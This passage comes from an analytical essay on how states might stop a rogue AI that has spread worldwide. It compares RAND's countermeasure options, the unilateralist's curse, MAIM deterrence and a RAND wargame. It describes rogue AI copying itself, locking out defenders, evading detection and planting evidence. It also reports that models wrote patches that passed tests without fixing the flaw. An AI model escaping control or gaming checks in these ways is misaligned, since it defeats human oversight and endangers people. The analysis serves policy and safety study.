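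The most direct test of the best-shot claim is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organization. Vermeer looked for actions that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take alone at short notice. The paper examines three: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global Internet, and specialized AI tools that attack the rogue AI. It leaves out physical strikes on power stations and computing sites because these looked hard to extend worldwide.

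The paper deals with an extreme case, an AI that threatens human well-being on a large scale and has spread worldwide or is about to. It also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an AI caught early. On the first day, the state where the AI is running may be able to stop it alone. But at the copying rate used earlier, with the number of copies doubling about every four days, one copy becomes a thousand in less than six weeks.

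Governments may not recognize when a single state could still stop a rogue AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger.

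### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer assumes that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, and covering all of it would take about 1,500.

Of the three options, this is the closest to a true best shot, because a state with enough weapons needs nobody's permission to launch them. But nobody knows how well it would work. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing facilities may weaken it even more. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off an actual pulse.

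The number of targets matters here too. If a pulse had an independent 0.95 chance of disabling each of thirty sites, it would have a 0.21 chance of disabling all thirty. An AI that recovered from a surviving backup would face opponents who had just wrecked much of their own power supply and communications.

The option also depends on how other nuclear-armed states respond. The launch would look to them like the start of a nuclear attack, so the United States would need to convince them of its intentions. Vermeer doubts that a pulse is viable on a global scale. Cutting power to the targets would do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation if the targets are few and known.

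### An Internet shutdown needs nearly everyone

Shutting down the Internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, each depending on a different group of organizations.

One way is through the backbone providers, the large companies whose networks connect all the others. A government would need to control most of them at the same time. No published list of these companies exists, and most are probably outside the United States. If all of them withdrew their routes, most of the Internet would become unreachable, but a capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks.

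Another way is through the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If each operator independently agreed with probability 0.9, all twelve would agree with probability 0.28. If the US government could compel the nine American operators, that probability would rise to 0.73, because only the three foreign operators could refuse.

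This method needs relatively few partners, but an AI could easily get around it. Many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also do without the directory, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", by storing the numerical addresses itself.

The most thorough way to shut down the internet is to disconnect the exchange points, where networks physically join. There are more than 1,000, as well as more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it would require near-unanimous international agreement. Even then, traffic could continue over private links and satellites.

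Some exchange points matter far more than others. Vermeer estimates that disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most Internet traffic. The task therefore resembles Cornes and Hartley's general formula, which gives each contributor its own weight. A small country with one minor exchange point could refuse without much effect. But the largest exchange points are in several countries, including Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, so the United States would need foreign partners. If twenty partners each complied independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all did would be 0.36.

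A global shutdown has its full effect only if nearly everyone takes part, though it looks like a best shot because one government could propose it and perhaps begin it. It also wouldn't remove any copies of the AI, so governments would still have to search their own computers and coordinate the search without the Internet.

The United States might be able to disconnect itself without other countries' help. Vermeer notes that withdrawing the routes of all the American backbone providers might isolate the country from the rest of the world. This would resemble the inland dike on Brooks's island, but it would not help against copies of the AI already inside the country.

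### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's remaining option is an AI tool, a system with a narrow purpose and little or no freedom to choose its own goals. One version would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find and remove copies of the rogue AI.

Either tool could in principle spread without any government's agreement, because it would break into computers much as the rogue AI does. This makes it closer to a best shot than a shutdown is. It would also be more precise than a nuclear pulse. Vermeer rates such tools as more likely to work than the other options, but they don't yet exist in this form, and several things could prevent them from working.

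The tool works only if it can get into the machine. A rogue AI might repair a machine's security flaws after capturing it, which would lock out any tool that relied on them. The machine's owner or the local authorities would then have to remove that copy, and authorities in a lax jurisdiction might not act.

The tool must also be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since limits that keep the tool under control could also make it too weak. But the tool could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather scattered machines and fight for each one. If ability depends mainly on computing power, this advantage could outweigh the limits.

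| Option | What one capable state could supply | What it would need from others | Effect on the AI if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Weapons and missiles | Restraint from other nuclear-armed states | Destroys some of its hardware |
| Backbone shutdown | Control of domestic providers | Most of the foreign providers | Slows its spread |
| Directory shutdown | Perhaps nine of 12 operators | The other three | Little, if it has stored addresses |
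| Disconnecting exchange points | Domestic sites and cables | Near-unanimous agreement for a full shutdown | Slows its spread |
| Hunter/killer AI | The tool and the computers to run it | Access to machines that the AI has closed off | Removes copies |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Planning ahead would let many countries respond quickly and locally at the same time, which one state could not organize alone after the AI had spread.

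### Discovering a fix is not installing it

Knowledge is easier to share than any of these actions. If one state works out how to recognize the AI's network traffic, it can send the method to every other government with almost no effort. It can share a patch, a change to a program that closes a security flaw, just as easily. Discovery is therefore a best-shot task, but the owners of the machines must still install the patch.

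Recent work shows that software flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count that the security company VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public records.

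| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings reported in total | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed findings that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 percent of the distinct listed flaws were marked as fixed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

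People are the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers also have to check the reports, some of which are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and judged that 19 did not describe security flaws.

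The 217 figure probably understates how much Glasswing has repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public ledger covers only open-source software, so partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without this work appearing in the ledger. The figures are therefore better evidence about software with many separate maintainers than about software in general.

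Firefox shows what one well-organized maintainer can do. Working with Firefox's developer, Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Later, with access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

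Whether deployment is a weaker-link task therefore depends on who controls the updates. If one company can update nearly every copy of a program, deployment is almost as centralized as discovery, and it hardly matters if a particular government is lax. If thousands of owners must each install the fix, the slowest remain exposed. Many of the cheap household devices that a rogue AI might use could also remain exposed, since their makers may never send an update.

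### A fix also helps the attacker

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backward from a patch to an attack used to require rare skills, but AI models can now do much of the work. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight working attacks by itself. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, has also produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

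A state that announces a countermeasure might therefore protect those who adopt it quickly but endanger those who don't. Suppose a fifth of the machines that still lack a patch install it each day. Of 10 million machines, about 1.1 million would remain unprotected after ten days, and the patch would show a rogue AI how to break into them. Publishing a detection method has a similar drawback, because it reveals what the AI must change about its behavior to avoid detection. Sending the method secretly to a few large companies first would reduce this problem, but governments outside the group would have to wait.

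Even so, a countermeasure doesn't have to reach every machine to be useful. In the copying model used earlier, each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, and ordinary corporate security removes about 7 percent of copies a day. Let u be the share of machines that a countermeasure makes immune. If the AI chooses its targets at random, each copy then makes only 0.2 × (1 − u) new copies a day. The number of copies shrinks when

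0.2 × (1 − u) < 0.07, or u > 0.65

Protecting about two-thirds of the machines would be enough to make the AI decline. A country that refused the countermeasure could not prevent that decline unless it had more than a third of the world's machines. Under these assumptions, deployment has a threshold structure and works much like a sum, because the protected machines in every country count toward the same total.

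The result changes if the AI attacks mostly within one country, or checks which machines are protected before it attacks. Suppose six countries have equal numbers of machines, and five countries protect 78 percent of theirs while the sixth protects none. The average is still 65 percent, but copies that stay within the sixth country increase by 13 percent a day until they run short of targets. The other five can make it hard for the AI to spread on their own networks, but copies will keep arriving from the sixth. "Weaker-link" therefore seems a fair description of deployment against an AI that chooses its targets well, but too pessimistic for one that spreads blindly.

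### Defensive AI in a world of several AI powers

Some hope that defensive AI could spare states much of this coordination. If several powers had strong AI systems that obeyed them, a rogue AI would have to avoid detection by all of them and then survive whatever any one of them did. If ten powers each had an independent 20% chance of detecting the AI in time, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did.

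Besides having more computing power, defenders can openly buy hardware and ask companies for help. They can also prepare before any attack, as Mozilla did, and this preparation works wherever the attack comes from. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligence that tried to do harm, they would also be safe from one that obeyed a criminal or a hostile government. They wouldn't have to rely on every developer to build AI safely.

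It is unclear whether AI can do the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair currently does more harm than good, although AI can still help under skilled supervision. They chose difficult flaws and began the work in May 2026, so results may be better with easier flaws or newer models. Firefox's experience suggests that AI and expert maintainers can work well together.

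Law and territory also favor the rogue AI. A police force's defensive AI would normally need permission to enter computers abroad, while the rogue AI would break in without it. A government could ignore foreign law in an emergency, but the owner of the computers might mistake the intrusion for an attack and try to stop it.

A deeper objection is that every AI power is also a possible source of rogue AI. If each power has a probability r of letting an AI escape and a probability s of stopping one that has escaped, and all of these chances are independent, then

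P(an AI escapes and nobody stops it) = [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] × (1 − s)ⁿ

This is the earlier model in which either of two defenses suffices, with escapes in place of havens. The table again uses illustrative values, r = 0.05 and s = 0.30. In the last column, a shared flaw defeats every defensive AI at once with probability 0.20.

| AI powers | An AI escapes and nobody stops it, if defenses are independent | The same, with a shared flaw |
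|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.089 |

When defenses are independent, the risk is highest with two or three powers and much lower with ten than with one, but with the shared flaw, it rises with every added power up to ten. The case for defensive AI in a world of many powers therefore depends heavily on how different their defenses are.

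The formula also leaves out speed. If an AI can do irreversible damage within hours, a defensive AI that needs a week to find that AI has a low s, however capable it is. Several strong but slow defenders would be little better than one.

### How many states could take the shot?

How many states could try to stop a rogue AI for everyone depends on the method. Only the United States, Russia and perhaps China have enough nuclear weapons and missiles to produce 150 electromagnetic pulses. Nine of the 12 root-server operators are in the United States. How many states could discover a countermeasure or build a hunter/killer AI depends on who can build the best AI models and how quickly others catch up.

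The companies with the strongest public models are American, and China is the most plausible second source of such models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

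A country without a leading developer can download an open-weight model. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test used.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General benchmark scores, December 2026 | 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
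| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figures are the most relevant here, and they show a somewhat longer lag than the general figures. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

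A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lead lets the top closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. If an AI escapes, a state that is six months behind cannot wait six months to catch up before it responds.

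Running a downloaded model is cheap by comparison. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against roughly $85 with a closed model of similar ability. If about twenty countries have large clusters, as in the earlier example, all of them could use open-weight models in the search. In Switzerland, a public consortium went further by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing all of it, including the data. Training a model is still much easier than matching the leading ones.

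Those twenty searches would not be independent. If they were, and each had a 0.05 chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 0.64. If the searches used only two models between them, and success depended entirely on the model, the probability would be about 0.10. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, because human experts and local data would make some difference.

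Companies are also the first to hold this capability. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes the three tiers of access Anthropic uses to decide which defenders may use its strongest models. Z.ai likewise gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. A government that cannot direct its leading company in an emergency may be less capable than its country's models suggest. A state with good security experts but no leading developer could become capable quickly if a company gave it access.

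In late 2026, probably one or two states could build a countermeasure that requires the most advanced AI, while perhaps twenty could search for one that does not. Nobody knows which kind would be needed. A competent security team with an older model might find a telltale pattern in the rogue AI's network traffic. Removing an AI that adapts to each attempt would probably require a system at least as capable.

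Whether one state can stop a rogue AI also depends on which AI has escaped. If it started as an open-weight model, the developers of the best closed models would have systems several months ahead of it, and AISI describes that lead as time for defenders to prepare. If it is an American company's unreleased model, other countries would have no model as strong to defend with. The United States might then have to rely on a closely related model to hunt the escaped AI, and that model could share the fault that made the original go rogue.

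## What are the dangers of letting any one state strike alone?

If any capable state may strike a rogue AI on its own judgment, one state's misjudgment is enough to cause a harmful strike. The strike could hit the wrong target, do more damage than the AI would have done, or start a war. Each additional capable state therefore increases both the chance of rescue and the chance of a disastrous mistake.

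A strike here means any forceful action against the AI that affects other countries, from bombing a data center to releasing a hunter/killer AI.

### One misjudgment is enough

Suppose a strike would do more harm than good, but each state has an independent 0.05 chance of judging it necessary. The chance that at least one state strikes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.23 for five states and 0.40 for ten. The same formula earlier gave the chance that at least one state finds a countermeasure, but here it gives the chance that at least one makes a mistake.

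The same formula gives the chance that at least one state carries out a needed strike. The table uses a probability of 0.60 that each state recognizes the need. Like the 0.05, this number is only illustrative.

| States able to strike | A needed strike happens | An unneeded strike happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.40 |

The first three states allowed to strike alone provide most of the benefit, but the chance of a mistaken strike keeps rising as more are added. If real and false alarms are equally common, and a mistaken strike does as much harm as a needed one does good, the best number of states is three. If nine alarms in ten are false, the best number is one. It is three again if a needed strike also does ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

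*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes this problem in general. In its model, each agent estimates how much an action would help or harm everyone, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent then acts wrongly 16 percent of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent. This happens because the most optimistic agent decides for everybody, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are correct on average.

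Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A self-copying tool used against a rogue AI could be similarly hard to recall.

The curse is weaker when an action is obviously terrible. If its true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten agents takes it is 1.3 percent. But this assumes the agents' errors stay small. If the errors are three times as large, perhaps because the AI is deceiving governments, the chance rises to 82 percent.

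### The price of deference

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position become less willing to act alone. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This could be difficult for governments, because showing how they track the AI might reveal their intelligence methods. Even after sharing, they might still disagree.

A state could instead discount its own estimate. If it is the only one in favor of a strike, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, therefore criticizes the idea that the curse afflicts even fully rational agents. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually make such calculations.

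The remaining option is to let the group decide, under the motto "comply in action, defy in thought." The capable states could follow existing law or hold a majority vote. If they had no time to vote, each could estimate how a vote would go.

The next table applies several voting rules to five states with the same probabilities as before.

| Rule | A needed strike goes ahead | An unneeded strike goes ahead |
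|---|---|---|
| Any one state may strike | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Two must agree | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Three must agree | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| All five must agree | 0.08 | less than one in a million |

Requiring a second state to agree prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken strikes but blocks a modest number of needed ones. A majority rule prevents nearly all the mistaken strikes but blocks almost a third of the needed ones. A unanimity rule blocks more than nine-tenths of the needed strikes. It turns the decision to strike from a best-shot task into a weakest-link one, because the most reluctant state decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

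Voting also takes time. If the AI's copies doubled every four days, an eight-day debate would leave four times as many to remove. And these figures assume that the states judge independently. If the AI planted evidence that convinced all five, none of these rules would prevent a mistaken strike.

Who should vote is also unclear. If three states could strike, two of them might favor a strike that would harm millions of people elsewhere who oppose it. A country whose power grid would fail in a strike has an obvious claim to be heard, even if it couldn't carry one out.

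The main objection to deference is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, relies on this concession. The successes may simply be more memorable than the failures, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, also consider the more troubling explanation that people are already too reluctant to act. If so, the curse may partly correct for this reluctance, and removing it could make matters worse.

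States facing a rogue AI may well be too reluctant to strike. When a strike is expensive or dangerous for the state that carries it out, states face a volunteer's dilemma, and a duty to defer would give each of them another excuse to wait. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a greater concern when striking involves little expense or danger for the striker.

### When a strike is cheap

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studies cheap actions that affect everyone. Free riding leaves the world with too little of something useful, while a "free driver" acts alone and gives the world more than most countries want. For example, putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might cost about $8 billion a year, so a medium-sized economy could do it without asking anyone.

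In the model, each country prefers a certain level of the action, and the outcome is the highest level that any of them prefers. A best-shot public good follows the same maximum rule, but here most countries are harmed by the amount above the level they prefer.

For example, suppose five equally populous countries want a hunter/killer AI to disable the most suspicious 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 percent of the world's computers, respectively. The country that prefers 10 percent can release its own version, so 10 percent are disabled. If each percentage point too many harms a country by 3 units and each point too few harms it by 1, the total harm is 90 units. Disabling 2 percent would minimize the total harm, at 14 units.

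Weitzman shows that a voting rule can reach this best level. When doing too much is three times as bad as doing too little, an increase should need three-quarters of the votes and a decrease only a quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would support going from 1 to 2 percent, but only three would support going from 2 to 3.

Better information can remedy the unilateralist's curse, but it would not stop a free driver, because countries may want different things even when they agree on the facts. A country that has lost its power grid to the AI would accept more collateral damage from a strike than one the AI has barely harmed.

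Weitzman's result holds only if all countries weigh the two kinds of error in the same way, and he admits that the proposal is almost certainly naive because few international votes are binding. The comparison also fits the release of a self-copying tool better than it fits a nuclear pulse. A state that has already built such a tool could release it at almost no expense, and perhaps anonymously, while a nuclear pulse would risk retaliation.

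### Blaming the wrong attacker

A government might also strike the wrong target because it cannot tell who attacked it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

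The first turn opened with a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

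| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because the answer determined what they wanted to do.

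| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

Participants saw the responses to China and to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation. Wrongly blaming China would therefore provoke a nuclear-armed country and drive away the partner most needed against the AI.

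If wrongly confronting China would be nine times as harmful as wrongly cooperating with it, confrontation makes sense only when a government is more than 90 percent sure that China is responsible for an attack. But participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, so a government might not wait for that much evidence.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these would require the United States to attack another country.

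Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted a back channel to Beijing ready before any crisis. But they worried that China or another state might exploit the emergency, and wanted ways to deter that.

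The exercises are suggestive but small. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of current or former government people. Everyone played an American official, so no one tested whether China would have agreed to cooperate. The scenario also revealed the culprit after a week, whatever participants had decided. The exercises show that attribution matters to people like the participants, but not how often they would blame the wrong culprit or how long it would take to find the right one.

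Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs and identified the main themes from notes. They did not report how many participants supported each response. They suggest giving future participants a tool for rapid attribution, which would help show how much difference it makes.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

Some strategists think the threat of a strike could make the world safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The threatened measures range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, and could extend to wider hostilities.

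Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might let one state dominate the rest. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, but they could attack its project, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. By this reasoning, a state that expects such an attack has less reason to start the project.

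The main example of a project worth deterring in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. The process might produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, so even the developer's allies would have reason to object.

MAIM could therefore prevent a rogue AI from arising, but it is not a plan for removing one that has spread.

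| | Strike on a rival's project | Strike on an AI that has already spread |
|---|---|---|
| Who might back down | The government behind the project | Probably nobody, since no government controls the AI |
| Location of targets | Mostly a few large data centers | Many countries, perhaps including the striker's own |
| Value of a delay | Gives the rivals time to negotiate | May be small if surviving copies can spread again |
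| Host government's likely wish | To protect the project | To remove the AI, though not necessarily by a foreign strike |

The number of sites also matters, because sabotaging a project at one site is a best-shot task, while removing an AI from many sites is a weakest-link task.

A government might mistake a strike against a rogue AI on its territory for an attack on the country itself. If a rogue AI occupied a Chinese data center and the United States bombed it, Chinese leaders might think the real target was China's own AI program. Warning them first would help only if they believed the warning.

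### Detection, thresholds and escalation

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other can still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI lacks many of the features that make MAD work. A missile attack is easy to see, but a state could hide an AI project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if the project were public, foreigners might not be able to tell how dangerous it was. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also stresses that rivals cannot see each other's progress well, and adds that retaliation is central to MAD but not to MAIM.

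Poor visibility becomes more dangerous as the number of AI powers grows. Suppose each power has an independent 5% chance of wrongly seeing any given rival's project as an imminent threat. Two powers make two such judgments, five make 20 and ten make 90. The chance of at least one unjustified attack is 10% with two powers, 64% with five and 99% with ten. These figures exaggerate the danger because they assume that every power has a project and attacks whenever it sees a threat. Even so, a system of mutual threats that is tolerably safe for two powers could be very dangerous for ten.

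Leaders' beliefs may matter more than what AI can do. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike against well-protected nuclear forces reliable. If he is right, a rival's lead in AI would be a poor reason to attack. But Karl Mueller points out that a leader who wrongly expected to become defenseless might attack anyway. Mueller also thinks China might not want to sabotage American projects, because it could let the United States make the discoveries and then copy them.

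Mueller divides the ways to avert such attacks into three groups: making AI facilities harder to damage, threatening retaliation, and rewarding restraint. Making facilities harder to damage conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Threatening retaliation is a weak deterrent to covert sabotage, because the victim may never learn who did it.

Another disagreement concerns the threshold at which states would strike. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that an intelligence recursion is a suitable one. Developers may approach it through many small improvements, none of which seems to justify an attack, and once it begins, it may move too fast for anyone to respond. On-site inspectors would help rivals watch for it, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to secure those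 inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a threat tied to a threshold that nobody can monitor gives rivals little leverage to obtain inspections. The essay recommends earlier and more visible thresholds, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage to deter anyone. The MIRI essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer can rebuild hardware and restore an earlier version of its model. The prospect of a delay may not deter a state that hopes to gain lasting dominance. Its rivals would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

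Such a war could become nuclear. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy statement under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might rather risk an American lead in AI than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened rivals would consider sabotage anyway, and MAIM would at least encourage them to discuss thresholds, begin with milder measures and accept inspections. They say an intelligence recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence in most projections, which would leave time to respond.

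They also argue that thresholds need not be exact. The United States has not specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

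The reply is convincing about the temptation to strike, which would exist whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM, but less so about mistakes. Talks and inspections could reduce mistakes, but rivals might refuse inspections for fear of revealing which targets to hit. Publicly accepting sabotage as a normal response could also make governments more willing to attack on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is itself a deterrent. But this does not help the victim of an attack decide whom to blame. If powers regularly sabotaged one another in secret, a rogue AI's first attacks could look like another foreign operation, especially since advanced AI might imitate another country's code and communications, as Wildeford and Delaney note. A government that already expected sabotage from China would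 be more likely to blame China for the AI's attack, the mistake that worried participants in RAND's exercises.

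## How did the two structures work against earlier threats?

In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by how many states must act to supply them. His main classes are the "single best effort" (best-shot), the "weakest link" and the "aggregate effort" (sum). In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) gives an asteroid-diversion system as an example of a single best effort and polio eradication as an example of a weakest link.

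Past efforts mostly fit these two structures. Ending smallpox required success in every country (weakest-link), while a single space agency was enough to move an asteroid (best-shot). But none of these threats could study its opponents on its own, as a rogue AI might. The closest case is the Conficker computer worm, whose human author watched the defenders and changed the worm in response.

### Smallpox

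Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, the year the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease. In October 1977, Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch it naturally.

Smallpox was a good target for eradication because it lived only in humans, nearly every patient developed an unmistakable rash, and vaccination gave long-lasting protection. People usually fell ill about two weeks after exposure, so health workers had time to find a patient's contacts and vaccinate them before they could infect others. Barrett lists similar conditions for eradication in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Yellow fever didn't meet them, and health officials gave up on eradicating it after they learned that monkeys carried it too. Copies of a rogue AI could similarly survive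 on offline backups and forgotten household devices.

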